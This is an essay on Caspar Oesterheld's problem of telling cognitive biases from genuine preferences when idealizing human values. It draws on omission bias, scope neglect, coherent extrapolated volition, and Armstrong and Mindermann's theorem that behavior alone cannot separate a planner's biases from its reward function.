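# Oesterheld's problem of telling biases from preferences when idealizing human values

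## What it means to idealize a preference

Preference idealization means replacing what someone now wants with what they would want under better conditions, such as fuller information or clearer thinking. Philosophers use it in theories of what makes a life go well, and some AI researchers have proposed it as a way to decide what a very powerful AI should aim for. Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the idea with an example in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Steve is holding a glass of clear liquid. A woman walks by, tells him she is very thirsty, and asks to drink from it, not knowing that the water contains poison. Oesterheld asks whether Steve should let her drink.

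Most people would say he should not. She does want to drink, but she would probably stop wanting to if she learned what was in the glass. Her *object-level preference*, which is what she wants or says she wants before any correction, is to drink. Her *idealized preference*, which is what she would want after the correction, is to leave the glass alone.

### Facts, arguments and biases

The case is easy because the woman's request depends on a false belief. She wants to quench her thirst and presumably to go on living, and she thinks drinking from the glass will do the first without endangering the second. If that belief were corrected, she would drop the request, but what she cares about would stay the same. Steve therefore only has to know what is in the glass and needs no opinion about what she ought to value.

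Oesterheld then applies the same reasoning to ethics. Most people find eating meat acceptable, but many of them know little about how similar animal minds are to human ones, or about conditions in factory farms and slaughterhouses. If that knowledge would change their minds, perhaps their idealized preferences favor vegetarianism. This case is less clear than the poisoned glass, because we can only guess at how people would react to the facts, and plenty of well-informed people eat meat. But there is a right answer about how they would react, and few meat eaters would object in principle to knowing more. Supplying facts is therefore the least disputed kind of idealization. The truth determines which beliefs are errors, and people generally want true beliefs because false ones make it harder to get whatever else they want.

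Moral arguments can change the values of someone who already knows all the relevant facts. Oesterheld mentions the original position, John Rawls's device of choosing principles for a society without knowing one's own place in it. He also mentions the drowning child, Peter Singer's argument that someone who would ruin their clothes to pull a child from a pond should make similar sacrifices for children far away. When such an argument changes a person's values, it is hard to say whether it revealed the values they had all along or gave them new ones. Oesterheld thinks some moral arguments may be illegitimate tricks of persuasion. His extreme case is a scripture that hypnotizes and brainwashes its reader, which nobody would want as a way of idealizing their values. The order in which people hear arguments is a more ordinary problem, since an early one can make them resist a later one.

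The remaining kind of correction, and the one Oesterheld's problem concerns, is the removal of cognitive biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure in judgment or choice from a stated standard of correctness. Sometimes the standard is obvious. A gambler who thinks a fair coin is due for tails after five heads has made a mistake about probability, and correcting him is much like telling the woman about the poison. Biases are harder to identify when the tendency lies in what a person values, because there may be no false belief to correct, and someone has to say what the correct preference would have been.

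Oesterheld's discussion of distance shows how hard that can be. He draws on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people tend to think concretely about things close to them in time, space or social relation, and abstractly about things far away. Their values differ accordingly. He expects that many people who favor legalizing cannabis would feel mildly annoyed or uncomfortable if their best friend, spouse or daughter started smoking it regularly. One could call this gap a bias that would vanish on reflection, and so remove it when idealizing, but would then have to decide whether the relaxed view of strangers' habits should give way to the uneasy view of the daughter's, or the other way round.

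Perhaps only concrete thinking produces real moral judgments, because someone thinking abstractly may picture the situation wrongly or not at all. On the other hand, Oesterheld cites experiments, summarized by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, in which abstract thinking seemed to capture the participants' values, while concrete thinking gave more weight to local circumstances such as social pressure and weak self-control. But as he notes, the same result could mean that abstract thinking makes people more hypocritical, and other research associates it with overconfidence. He finds useful and legitimate moral arguments of both types and suggests that neither way of thinking is superior in general. More experiments of this kind could describe the gap between abstract and concrete judgments in more detail, but they could not establish whether the gap is a mistake, or which judgments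 to keep, without a standard from outside the data.

Economists have had a version of this dispute about ordinary choices. Many behavioral economists correct people's "biases" to recover their "true preferences". Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, traces one widely used method to a 2001 paper by Bleichrodt, Pinto Prades and Wakker. They proposed it to deal with inconsistent survey answers, but later economists used it for a much more ambitious purpose, helping individuals avoid supposed mistakes in their private choices. Sugden argues that the concepts of true preference and bias both lack an empirical basis.

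Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, describes a debate over "preference purification". Some scholars regard it as a familiar phenomenon, while others think it incoherent because it seems to assume a rational agent hidden inside each person, which they find psychologically implausible. Beck tries to advance the debate by separating procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how a person arrives at an attitude, and structural rationality concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Each notion provides its own standard of error, and preferences can meet one standard while failing the other. A person may deliberate carefully and still have preferences that clash, or have consistent preferences without having thought about any of them.

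So Sugden's point does not rule out debiasing altogether, because the standard of error might be a principle of reasoning that the person already accepts rather than an empirical discovery. But whoever does the debiasing then has to explain which standard they are using and why it binds this person, which Steve did not have to do for the thirsty woman.

### Why anyone idealizes

Given these difficulties, idealizing people's preferences is harder than taking them at their word. The main reason to do it anyway is that getting what one wants can turn out badly by one's own lights. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. Sobel is writing about subjective accounts of well-being, on which a person's own attitudes determine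 what is good for her. Defenders of these accounts tend to concede that her actual attitudes can lead her away from what would benefit her. An obvious way to still let her attitudes determine what is good for her is to consult the ones she would have in better conditions.

Full-information theories of well-being idealize a person's preferences by asking what the person would want under better conditions, and they differ in how demanding those conditions are. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person confronts the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt wanted the test to use only facts and logic, with no prior view about which desires are good.

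Peter Railton's paper "Moral Realism" (1986) gives an example similar to the poisoned glass. Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable, craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who fully understands his condition and circumstances, and asks what this Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want. Railton treats the informed Lonnie as an adviser because copying his desires would mislead the actual Lonnie. For example, a fully informed person has no use for a map, even though a lost person needs one.

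The economist John Harsanyi went further by distinguishing the preferences people show in their behavior from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning possible, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Only the first condition resembles telling the woman about the poison. To apply the other two, someone must already know what careful reasoning looks like and which states of mind distort it. The theory therefore has to deal with cognitive biases, and it needs a standard for identifying them.

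Harsanyi was also a utilitarian, and he wanted moral calculations to add up true preferences. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines preference utilitarianism as the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximizes overall preference satisfaction. If the calculation counted only object-level preferences, handing over the poisoned glass would count as satisfying one, an embarrassing result that idealization avoids.

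Zinke also points out that one can satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Idealization is not quite either of these. If Steve tells the woman about the poison, her preference changes, and she can ask questions or decide that he is lying. If he silently pours the water away, he acts on a preference that she does not yet have and that he has only predicted. That prediction is safe in the case of poison but much less safe for a contested moral view, where the person relying on it can override what others say they want while claiming to serve them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* discusses a related objection from critics of such theories, who worry about economists endorsing unjustified paternalism.

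Oesterheld came to the subject through his 2017 paper on superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that an agent should cooperate with others who reason in similar ways, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose twenty people each receive the same letter. Anyone who cooperates gives every other participant $2, and anyone who defects keeps $5. If all defect, each gets $5, and if all cooperate, each gets $38. Oesterheld argues that when the participants think sufficiently alike, each should cooperate, since that makes it more likely that the rest do too. He then applies the argument to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do, most of whom we can never meet. If we give weight to their values, that makes it more likely that they give weight to ours.

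An agent who accepts this has to work out what the others want, which Oesterheld thinks is difficult even with a complete model of them. Humans are not rational in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense, so their choices cannot all be described as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. They also cannot fully report their goals. Evolution produced different values separately, so these are unlikely to form a coherent whole. Anyone extracting preferences from humans has to decide how far to idealize those preferences, and the decision affects what counts as helping. Oesterheld asks, for example, whether reducing meat consumption should count as a benefit to people who approve of eating meat but could be convinced otherwise.

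### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious use of idealization in AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in a 2004 essay of that name. He asked what goal to give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. His answer was that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

The AI starts with humanity's present beliefs and wishes, including people's wishes about what sort of people to be. It then extrapolates what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts on the extrapolated wishes where they converge, and is supposed to hold back where they scatter or conflict.

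Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision, while giving him the box with the diamond respects what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Like the poisoned glass, this example corrects a factual mistake, so it covers the part of CEV about knowing more. The part about thinking better is harder to specify, because an AI that extrapolates how people would think without their biases needs some way to decide which of their mental habits are biases. A wrong answer built into this procedure could affect everyone, whereas Steve's decision affects one thirsty woman.

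### Oesterheld's post

Oesterheld discussed this difficulty in a 2017 blog post, "Is it a bias or just a preference?" In his paper, which the Center on Long-Term Risk dates to August 2017, he lists the post as further reading on "the specific issue of removing cognitive biases from preferences". He also credits the poisoned-glass story to a recent blog post, very likely the same one.

The Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, published the paper. The post seems to have been a more personal effort, since Oesterheld calls it "my blog post". It probably appeared on his own blog, *The Universe from an Intentional Stance*, where he also posted a summary of the paper that September. He later completed a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. According to MATS's profile page *Caspar Oesterheld*, he now works at Redwood Research on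 how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check. The question in his post is arguably one of these.

Oesterheld's problem is how to tell whether a tendency is a bias or a preference when idealizing a person's preferences. Suppose that someone's moral judgments show a pattern that psychologists have cataloged as a bias. The pattern may be a flaw in her thinking, so that removing it would reveal what she really wants, just as telling the thirsty woman about the poison would. Or it may be part of what she wants, so that removing it would leave her with somebody else's values.

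## When a moral judgment looks like a known bias

Biases are often easy to recognize when nothing moral is at stake. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives anchoring as an example in *Three anchorings*. Experimenters ask people for the last two digits of their social security number, then whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and finally how much they would pay. The digits influence the price people name. Almost everyone agrees this is a bias, and no one defends it by saying people like their prices to resemble a number they have just heard.

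Armstrong then replaces the number that influences the price, first with the seller's attitude and then with the taste of the chocolate. Someone who pays more to a friendly seller may be making a mistake, or may enjoy dealing with friendly people. Someone who pays more for better chocolate is not making a mistake. We judge which influences are mistakes using our own ideas about what is worth paying for, and people mostly agree about chocolate but often disagree about moral questions.

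### The debunking argument

A debunking argument holds that a judgment deserves less trust because of what caused it. Applied to biases, it goes like this:

1. In some non-moral choices, a certain tendency leads people into plain error.
2. The same tendency would lead people to make a certain moral judgment, whether or not the judgment reflected anything they care about.
3. So their making the judgment is weak evidence that they care about it, and anyone idealizing their preferences should be suspicious of it.

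Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future* that our moral intuitions are less reliable than we might have hoped. People have accepted morally absurd practices in the past, psychologists have found many biases in moral judgment, and common moral convictions contradict one another. He recommends being especially suspicious of any intuition that fits the pattern of a bias, even when we feel confident that it is not simply a product of that bias. An intuition's seeming sincere on introspection is therefore not enough to clear it of suspicion.

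Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance a woman cares about some moral distinction for its own sake, and that if she does, she will judge cases accordingly 90% of the time. If people who don't care about the distinction would judge the same way only 20% of the time, her judgment should raise our confidence that she cares from 50% to about 82%. But if a known bias would make 80% of those people judge the same way, our confidence should rise only to about 53%. The bias makes her judgment much weaker evidence that she cares, but it gives us no evidence that she doesn't, so we should look for other evidence before deleting the distinction from her values.

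The usual reply is that every moral judgment has a cause. Our conviction that torture is wrong also comes from upbringing and from emotions that evolution shaped. If having a cause were enough to discredit a judgment, it would discredit every moral judgment, including those that support the debunker's own ethics.

This reply works against anyone who thinks that explaining a judgment is enough to refute it. A more careful debunker can say that the kind of cause matters. Gears explain where a clock's hands point whether the clock is running or stopped, but only a clock stopped at noon would show noon regardless of the time. On this view, a bias is like a stopped clock because it would produce the same judgment whatever the truth was.

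The time of day does not depend on the clock, and a moral realist believes that the answers to moral questions likewise do not depend on anyone's attitudes, so a realist can say that moral judgments should match those answers. The clock comparison is harder to apply to preferences, because someone idealizing a woman's preferences is trying to find out what she wants, and the tendency in question may be part of that. For example, evolution presumably explains why parents care more about their own children than about strangers' children, and parents would feel this way whether or not their children deserved it. Few people would call this a bias that should be removed. So the debunker also has to show that the tendency interferes with the person's values rather than being part of them.

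### Omission bias

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. In 1990 the psychologists Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate.

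For a parent who only wants the child to survive, any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000 is an improvement. Baron and Ritov (1994) report in *Reference points and omission bias* that most people answered well below 9, and that those who showed this reluctance tolerated about 5 on average. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. A parent who stops at 5 would turn down a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000, leaving the child more likely to die.

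Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the studies show either an omission or a bias. They also complain that balancing small probabilities is awkward, and that it would be simpler to ask people whether they would vaccinate. If the numbers confused the participants, their answers may show little about how they weigh action against inaction.

Still, the pattern also appears where no one's life is at risk. Baron and Ritov told 62 students about two investors, one who had kept his shares and one who had switched. Each made 6,000 shekels but would have made 4,000 more with the other choice. Forty-two students thought the one who had kept his shares would feel better. When both investors had instead ended up with the better outcome, more students thought the one who had switched would feel better, though that difference could have been due to chance. So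 people may react more strongly to the results of actions, good or bad, rather than always favoring inaction.

In the best-known moral example, a tennis player named John knows that his opponent, Ivan Lendl, is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it when Lendl orders it himself, and John says nothing. In the original study, by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 10 of 33 people thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet.

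In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans. This time each participant saw only one ending of the story, so nobody could compare the two. Those who read about an action still rated the behavior more immoral than those who read about inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation. The same happened with a story about a witness who either lies to the police or tells them nothing.

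These participants also thought that people who acted had intended the harm more than people who did nothing. Part of the difference in moral judgment may therefore come from a belief about intentions, and an idealizer could correct that belief just as Steve could tell the thirsty woman about the poison. The belief probably does not explain the whole difference. The original experiment showed people both endings side by side to make clear that John's intention was the same, and about a third of them still judged the action worse.

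Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average effect of similar size, 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and some of their tests suggested that journals had favored positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This counts somewhat against the debunking argument, which uses decisions such as vaccination, where the tendency looks most like an error, to cast doubt on moral judgments. If the same error were behind both, one might expect the effect to be at least as strong in decisions. But with so few samples, the difference is only a hint that something else contributes to the moral judgments.

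### Doing and allowing

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. Philosophers have defended this distinction at length, and much of medical practice and law reflects it. Whether this view is the same error as refusing the vaccine depends partly on why the refusal is an error.

Baron and Ritov note that omission bias persists even when people are aware of it, so one cannot prove that it is a bias by showing that people break rules they themselves endorse. They call it a bias because it stops people from achieving their goals, by which they mean "goals concerning outcomes". This makes sense for a parent whose goal is to keep a child alive. But someone who believes in the moral distinction may also have the goal of not killing anyone, which concerns her own conduct as well as the outcome. Counting only goals about outcomes makes her distinction a bias by definition. If goals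 about conduct count too, even some of the reluctant parents may be making no mistake, because they may dread causing their child's death more than they dread the flu.

A defender of the distinction can also point out that the vaccine case is unusual because the same child faces both risks, so the parent is not sacrificing one person for another. Baron and Ritov mention another case, in which seeding a hurricane would reduce the total harm but hurt different people. It is consistent to vaccinate the child and still object to seeding the hurricane. Ritov and Baron's original paper is compatible with this position, since it describes omission bias as an "overgeneralization" of the distinction between acts and omissions to a case where it is irrelevant, which suggests that the distinction is relevant in other cases.

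One of their findings seems to favor the defender. The bias shrank sharply when the researchers told people that the children whom the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would otherwise have died of flu. We would expect this if people were concerned about creating new victims rather than simply averse to acting. But Baron and Ritov offer another explanation, that people give losses more weight than gains. Deaths from the vaccine normally look like a loss, and the flu deaths it prevents look like a separate gain. When the same children die either way, people may count all the deaths together, and the extra weight on losses disappears. An idealizer who accepts this explanation might correct the tendency, while one who thinks people care about new victims would keep it.

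*Are Moral Judgments Rational?* examines more than a dozen apparent contradictions in moral reasoning. It finds that many departures from utilitarian thinking, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, reflect familiar non-moral biases, while others come from firm moral rules or from values that people treat as sacred. This seems more plausible than explaining all such departures in the same way. An idealizer therefore has to examine moral judgments one at a time and can't dismiss one just because it resembles a bias.

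### Scope neglect

Scope neglect means giving too little weight to the size of a problem. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. The researchers asked three groups how much they would pay for nets that would save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

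One explanation, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and name a sum that matches how they feel about it. The number of birds hardly affects the picture, so it hardly affects the sum. If this is right, people could value every bird equally and still give these answers, because they misjudge the scale.

But the answers also fit someone who values additional birds less. She might think it terrible for a region to do nothing about its drowning birds, and care much less about whether it saves a few thousand or many. For her, the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 and the next 198,000 are worth only another $8. (The slight drop from $80 to $78 is presumably noise.)

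These two interpretations lead to different policies. Suppose a town has already saved 2,000 birds and could save the other 198,000 for $20 per household. If additional birds really matter less, saving them is worth only $8 to each household ($88 minus $80), and the town should not pay for it. If every bird matters equally, the value of a bird depends on which answer we trust. It is 4 cents if we trust the $80 for 2,000 birds, and less than a twentieth of a cent if we trust the $88 for 200,000. Saving the other 198,000 is then worth over $7,900 per household at the higher value and about $87 at the lower one, so the town should pay for it either way. We cannot tell which interpretation is right from a survey that collects only such sums. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later turned this difficulty into a general theorem about inferring preferences from behavior.

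The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the survey also described the birds as a share of their population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%". People who care about the species rather than individual birds could reasonably have treated all these shares as small. People may instead have been paying for the satisfaction of having helped, which costs about the same however many birds survive. Each group also saw only one number, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, and someone who saw all three might have given quite different sums.

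Scope neglect looks more like an error when people are protecting themselves. Yudkowsky also cites a study by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell in which making the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water about 600 times larger raised the amount people would pay to avoid it only from $3.78 to $15.23. It is hard to see what preference could justify this. Both sums are small, so a limited budget cannot explain it, and people do not usually become indifferent to dying as it becomes more likely.

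Suppose someone thinks a future with two trillion happy people would be better than a future with one trillion, but less than twice as good. A debunker will say that nobody can imagine a trillion people, let alone feel the difference between one trillion and two. Even someone who valued every life equally would therefore probably feel that the second trillion added little. By Beckstead's standard, this intuition deserves special suspicion.

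Yet some philosophers hold this view on reflection. Thomas Hurka argued in 1983 that an additional life may add less value when the population is already large. People who understand the numbers well can hold such a view and write it as a formula. For example, if value grew with the square root of the population, two trillion people would be about 1.41 times as good as one trillion.

The disagreement affects how much risk to take. Suppose the choice is between a certain future of one trillion people and a gamble with a 60% chance of two trillion and a 40% chance of nobody. The gamble is worth 1.2 times as much as the certain future if every life adds the same value, but only about 0.85 times as much under the square-root formula. Someone who removes the intuition as a bias would therefore accept a 40% chance of extinction that someone who keeps it would refuse.

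The bird survey gives only limited support for removing it. The birds already exist and will drown without the nets, whereas most of the two trillion people would never exist if we chose the smaller future. One can believe that every existing creature has an equal claim to rescue and still doubt that creating twice as many people makes the world twice as good. The survey is a good reason to distrust a vague feeling that a trillion more people would not matter much, but a much weaker reason to distrust the considered view of someone who can explain why she holds it.

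### Whether a true preference lies underneath

So far the choice has been between a bias that hides what someone values and a tendency that is part of what she values. Some economists reject the assumption behind the first option. In a 2016 paper, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that behavioral economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, biases come from the shell, and "purifying" someone's preferences means finding out what the inner agent wants. The three critics see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

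Their argument uses a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning ability and self-control, he might not always choose the same dessert, because reasoning does not determine whether cake is better than fruit, and he might feel more like eating whatever he sees first. Removing his limitations would not necessarily uncover a stable preference, because he may never have had one.

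*Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgments can reverse when researchers ask for them in a different way. It concludes that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot, as they do with preferences for consumer goods. If the bird survey's respondents did this, there may be no fact about whether they "really" valued each bird equally before the survey.

Sugden has since contrasted debiasing with what he calls regularisation. An agency can adjust inconsistent survey answers until they are usable, without claiming to have discovered what anyone truly wants. This is more modest, and probably more honest. But the agency would still have to choose between valuing every bird equally and valuing additional birds less, and it could no longer defend its choice as what people really want.

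Beck replies that purification does not need an inner rational agent, because it can rely on structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together. A parent might want above all for her child to survive, believe that the vaccine is safer than the flu, and still refuse the vaccine. We can see that her attitudes clash without imagining a perfectly rational parent inside her. The rational agent is then only a standard for judging her attitudes.

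Roberto Fumagalli defends informed-preference theories of welfare against this and other recent objections in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. A claim about what people would want if they knew more need not describe anything already inside them. The thirsty woman would refuse the water if she knew about the poison, and this is true even though no informed version of her exists.

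These replies seem to me to answer the charge that purification makes no sense, but they do not show that it has a unique result. Jay Jian's work on comparisons suggests why.

Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, describes Chad, who has to choose between his marriage and a new relationship. He cherishes the marriage when he considers it on its own, but the new relationship seems delightfully quirky by comparison, so he chooses it. Once the marriage is over, the new relationship loses its appeal because he no longer has the marriage to contrast it with. Jian argues that the contrast distorted Chad's judgment. Yet Chad's comparisons could still form a complete and consistent ranking of his options, so checking them for consistency would not reveal the distortion.

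Even when attitudes clash, there is usually more than one way to reconcile them. The reluctant parent could vaccinate her child. She could also decide that her child's survival was never her only concern, and that she also cares about not causing the child's death herself. Either change would make her attitudes consistent, but only the first would treat her reluctance as a bias.

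## Why behavior alone cannot separate bias from preference

We cannot find out which of a person's tendencies are biases just by watching her, however long we watch. Armstrong has a toy example that shows why. A woman bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so she does best to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to her. She values her favorite kind, milk or dark, at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each sale the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and then announces the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The woman is prone to anchoring, so hearing 60 raises her bid by €10 and hearing 0 lowers it by €10.

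| Number heard | Chocolate on sale | Bid if she prefers milk | Bid if she prefers dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | milk | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | milk | €30 | €20 |
| 60 | dark | €40 | €50 |
| 0 | dark | €20 | €30 |

A second bidder might have no biases but enjoy naming prices close to a number she has just heard, and this enjoyment might be worth €10 to her. She would make exactly the same bids as the first, so nobody could tell from the bids which of them is biased.

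That might not matter much, since both women like the same chocolate. But Armstrong adds another possible bias, a reaction to words. Suppose the pleasant sound of "sweet" adds €10 to a bid, and the unpleasant sound of "sour" subtracts €10. Before the random number's effect, a woman who prefers dark chocolate will then bid €40 for milk (30 + 10) and €30 for dark (40 − 10), just like a woman who prefers milk. Someone who used her bids to choose her a present would buy milk chocolate, which she likes less.

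Some experiments would help, such as letting the bidder pick the number herself. The woman who enjoys matching numbers would pick 0, so she could enjoy naming a low price. A woman who knew she was prone to anchoring would pick the price she already meant to bid, and one who didn't know might pick at random. Similarly, calling the dark chocolate "full-bodied" instead of "sour" would show whether someone was reacting to the word.

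These tests separate the explanations listed so far, but we can always invent others. For example, the unbiased bidder might also enjoy naming her real valuation whenever someone lets her pick a number. She would then again behave just like the woman who knows about her anchoring. Armstrong's answer is that this extra taste sounds contrived to us because we already assume a lot about people, such as that they want money and don't care about matching random numbers. An observer without those assumptions would have no reason to dismiss it.

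### Reward, planner and policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general result about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behavior. A reward function, R, represents what the agent wants, here by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A policy, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner, p, maps a reward function to a policy, rationally or not, so it contains all of a person's reasoning ability and biases.

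A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. Someone who wanted what R rewards and pursued it the way p does would then behave exactly as π describes. In the auction, the policy is one column of bids. The "prefers milk" column is compatible with an anchored planner who likes milk chocolate, and also with a rational planner who likes both milk chocolate and matching numbers.

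Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More observation therefore would not help, and the only remaining task is to split π into p and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. The bids in the table are therefore compatible with a woman who loves chocolate, a woman who hates it, and a woman who cares only about the weather. Researchers call results like this "no free lunch" theorems, because they show that no method of inference can succeed without some assumption about the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann compare theirs to David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought"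 from an "is".

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists face a similar problem because infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple theories. This preference is enough to overcome most no-free-lunch results, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that it is not enough to overcome theirs.

They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

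- The person is indifferent. Her reward is zero whatever happens, and her planner simply produces π.
- The person is fully rational. She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the highest reward.
- The person is anti-rational. She gets −1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the *lowest* reward.

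Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function produces the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

The true pair is probably more complicated. It has to specify which of the person's tendencies are biases and how strong each one is, including details such as why anchoring seems to affect prices for chocolate more than prices for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgments about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. This suggests that the true pair contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't. If so, a preference for simplicity counts against the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally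 and call it a conjecture.

A related result does not depend on the conjecture. Take the true pair and reverse the reward function, so that everything the person wants becomes something she wants to avoid. Then reverse the planner too, so that it treats every reward function as its opposite. The two changes cancel out and her behavior stays the same, while the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore gives us little reason to think that a person wants what she seems to want rather than the exact opposite. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these results assume a language in which such reversals are short.)

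In physics, choosing the wrong theory from a set that all make the same predictions would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. The theory is implausible, but an engineer could use it to calculate orbits correctly. An AI that acts on someone's preferences needs more than correct predictions of her behavior, because two accounts that predict the same behavior may imply opposite actions for the AI.

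Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an AI could do if it has no information about a person's reward function. The AI's *regret* is the value the person would get from the best possible policy minus the value she gets from the policy the AI follows. For any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

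Suppose an AI must pick a chocolate for the bidder, and the kind she likes is worth 1 to her while the other is worth −1. If it always picks milk and she likes dark, she gets −1 instead of 1, a regret of 2, which is the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever kind she likes. If the AI assumes nothing about how people pursue their goals, it cannot guarantee a lower expected regret with any strategy, even after watching every auction ever held. This is a worst-case bound, so it does not mean that an AI would usually do this badly.

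### How this differs from ordinary ambiguity

IRL researchers already knew that behavior does not fully determine a reward function, even for a perfectly rational agent. For instance, doubling all the rewards doesn't change what the agent should do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the remaining ambiguity exactly for agents that are rational apart from some randomness. Unlimited data from one environment determines their rewards only up to a "shaping" term, which adds rewards and penalties that cancel out over time and leave the agent's best choices unchanged.

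Other ambiguities shrink when we observe the agent in different environments. A commuter who always walks along the river may like the river, or it may just be the quickest way to work. If she moves to a city where the river route is slower, we can find out by seeing whether she still takes it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred rewards will carry over to new environments, even when the rewards are not fully determined.

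This works because we assume the commuter chooses well. Without that assumption, she might take the slow river route because she likes it, because she misjudges distances, or out of habit, even though she would rather be on the bus. Moving her to a third city gives us more behavior to explain, but each explanation can fit that behavior if we pair it with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do in every city and still cannot tell which explanation is right.

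### Objections

One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) praised it highly. Another complained that it made strong claims about human irrationality without any experiments on humans, and added that existing inverse reinforcement learning methods perform well enough even though they may not recover the true reward. The lack of experiments seems to me a weak objection to a mathematical result. The point about performance is better, but those methods perform well by assuming something about the planner, and the theorem concerns what happens without such assumptions.

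The remaining reviewer said that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity new and important, but said it relied on an unjustified assumption that the true pair is complex even for someone who knows the policy. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found that assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little novelty in the theorem.

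Other critics question the claim about complexity. They suggest that the shortest way to describe what a person does may be to describe what she wants and how she pursues it. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer than it. Armstrong replies that the true pair also specifies how far the person falls short of her goals in every situation. This takes extra code unless there is a short way to calculate it from her behavior, and nobody has found one. That is some evidence for the conjecture, but people have also failed to find short descriptions of many things that turned out to have them.

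Even if the critics are right, the reversed pair remains a problem. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves a hypothesis's probability, so if the reversal took ten extra bits, the reversed pair would be about a thousand times less likely than the true one. But a different programming language could make the reversed pair shorter, and it would be odd if the choice of language determined whether people want happiness or misery.

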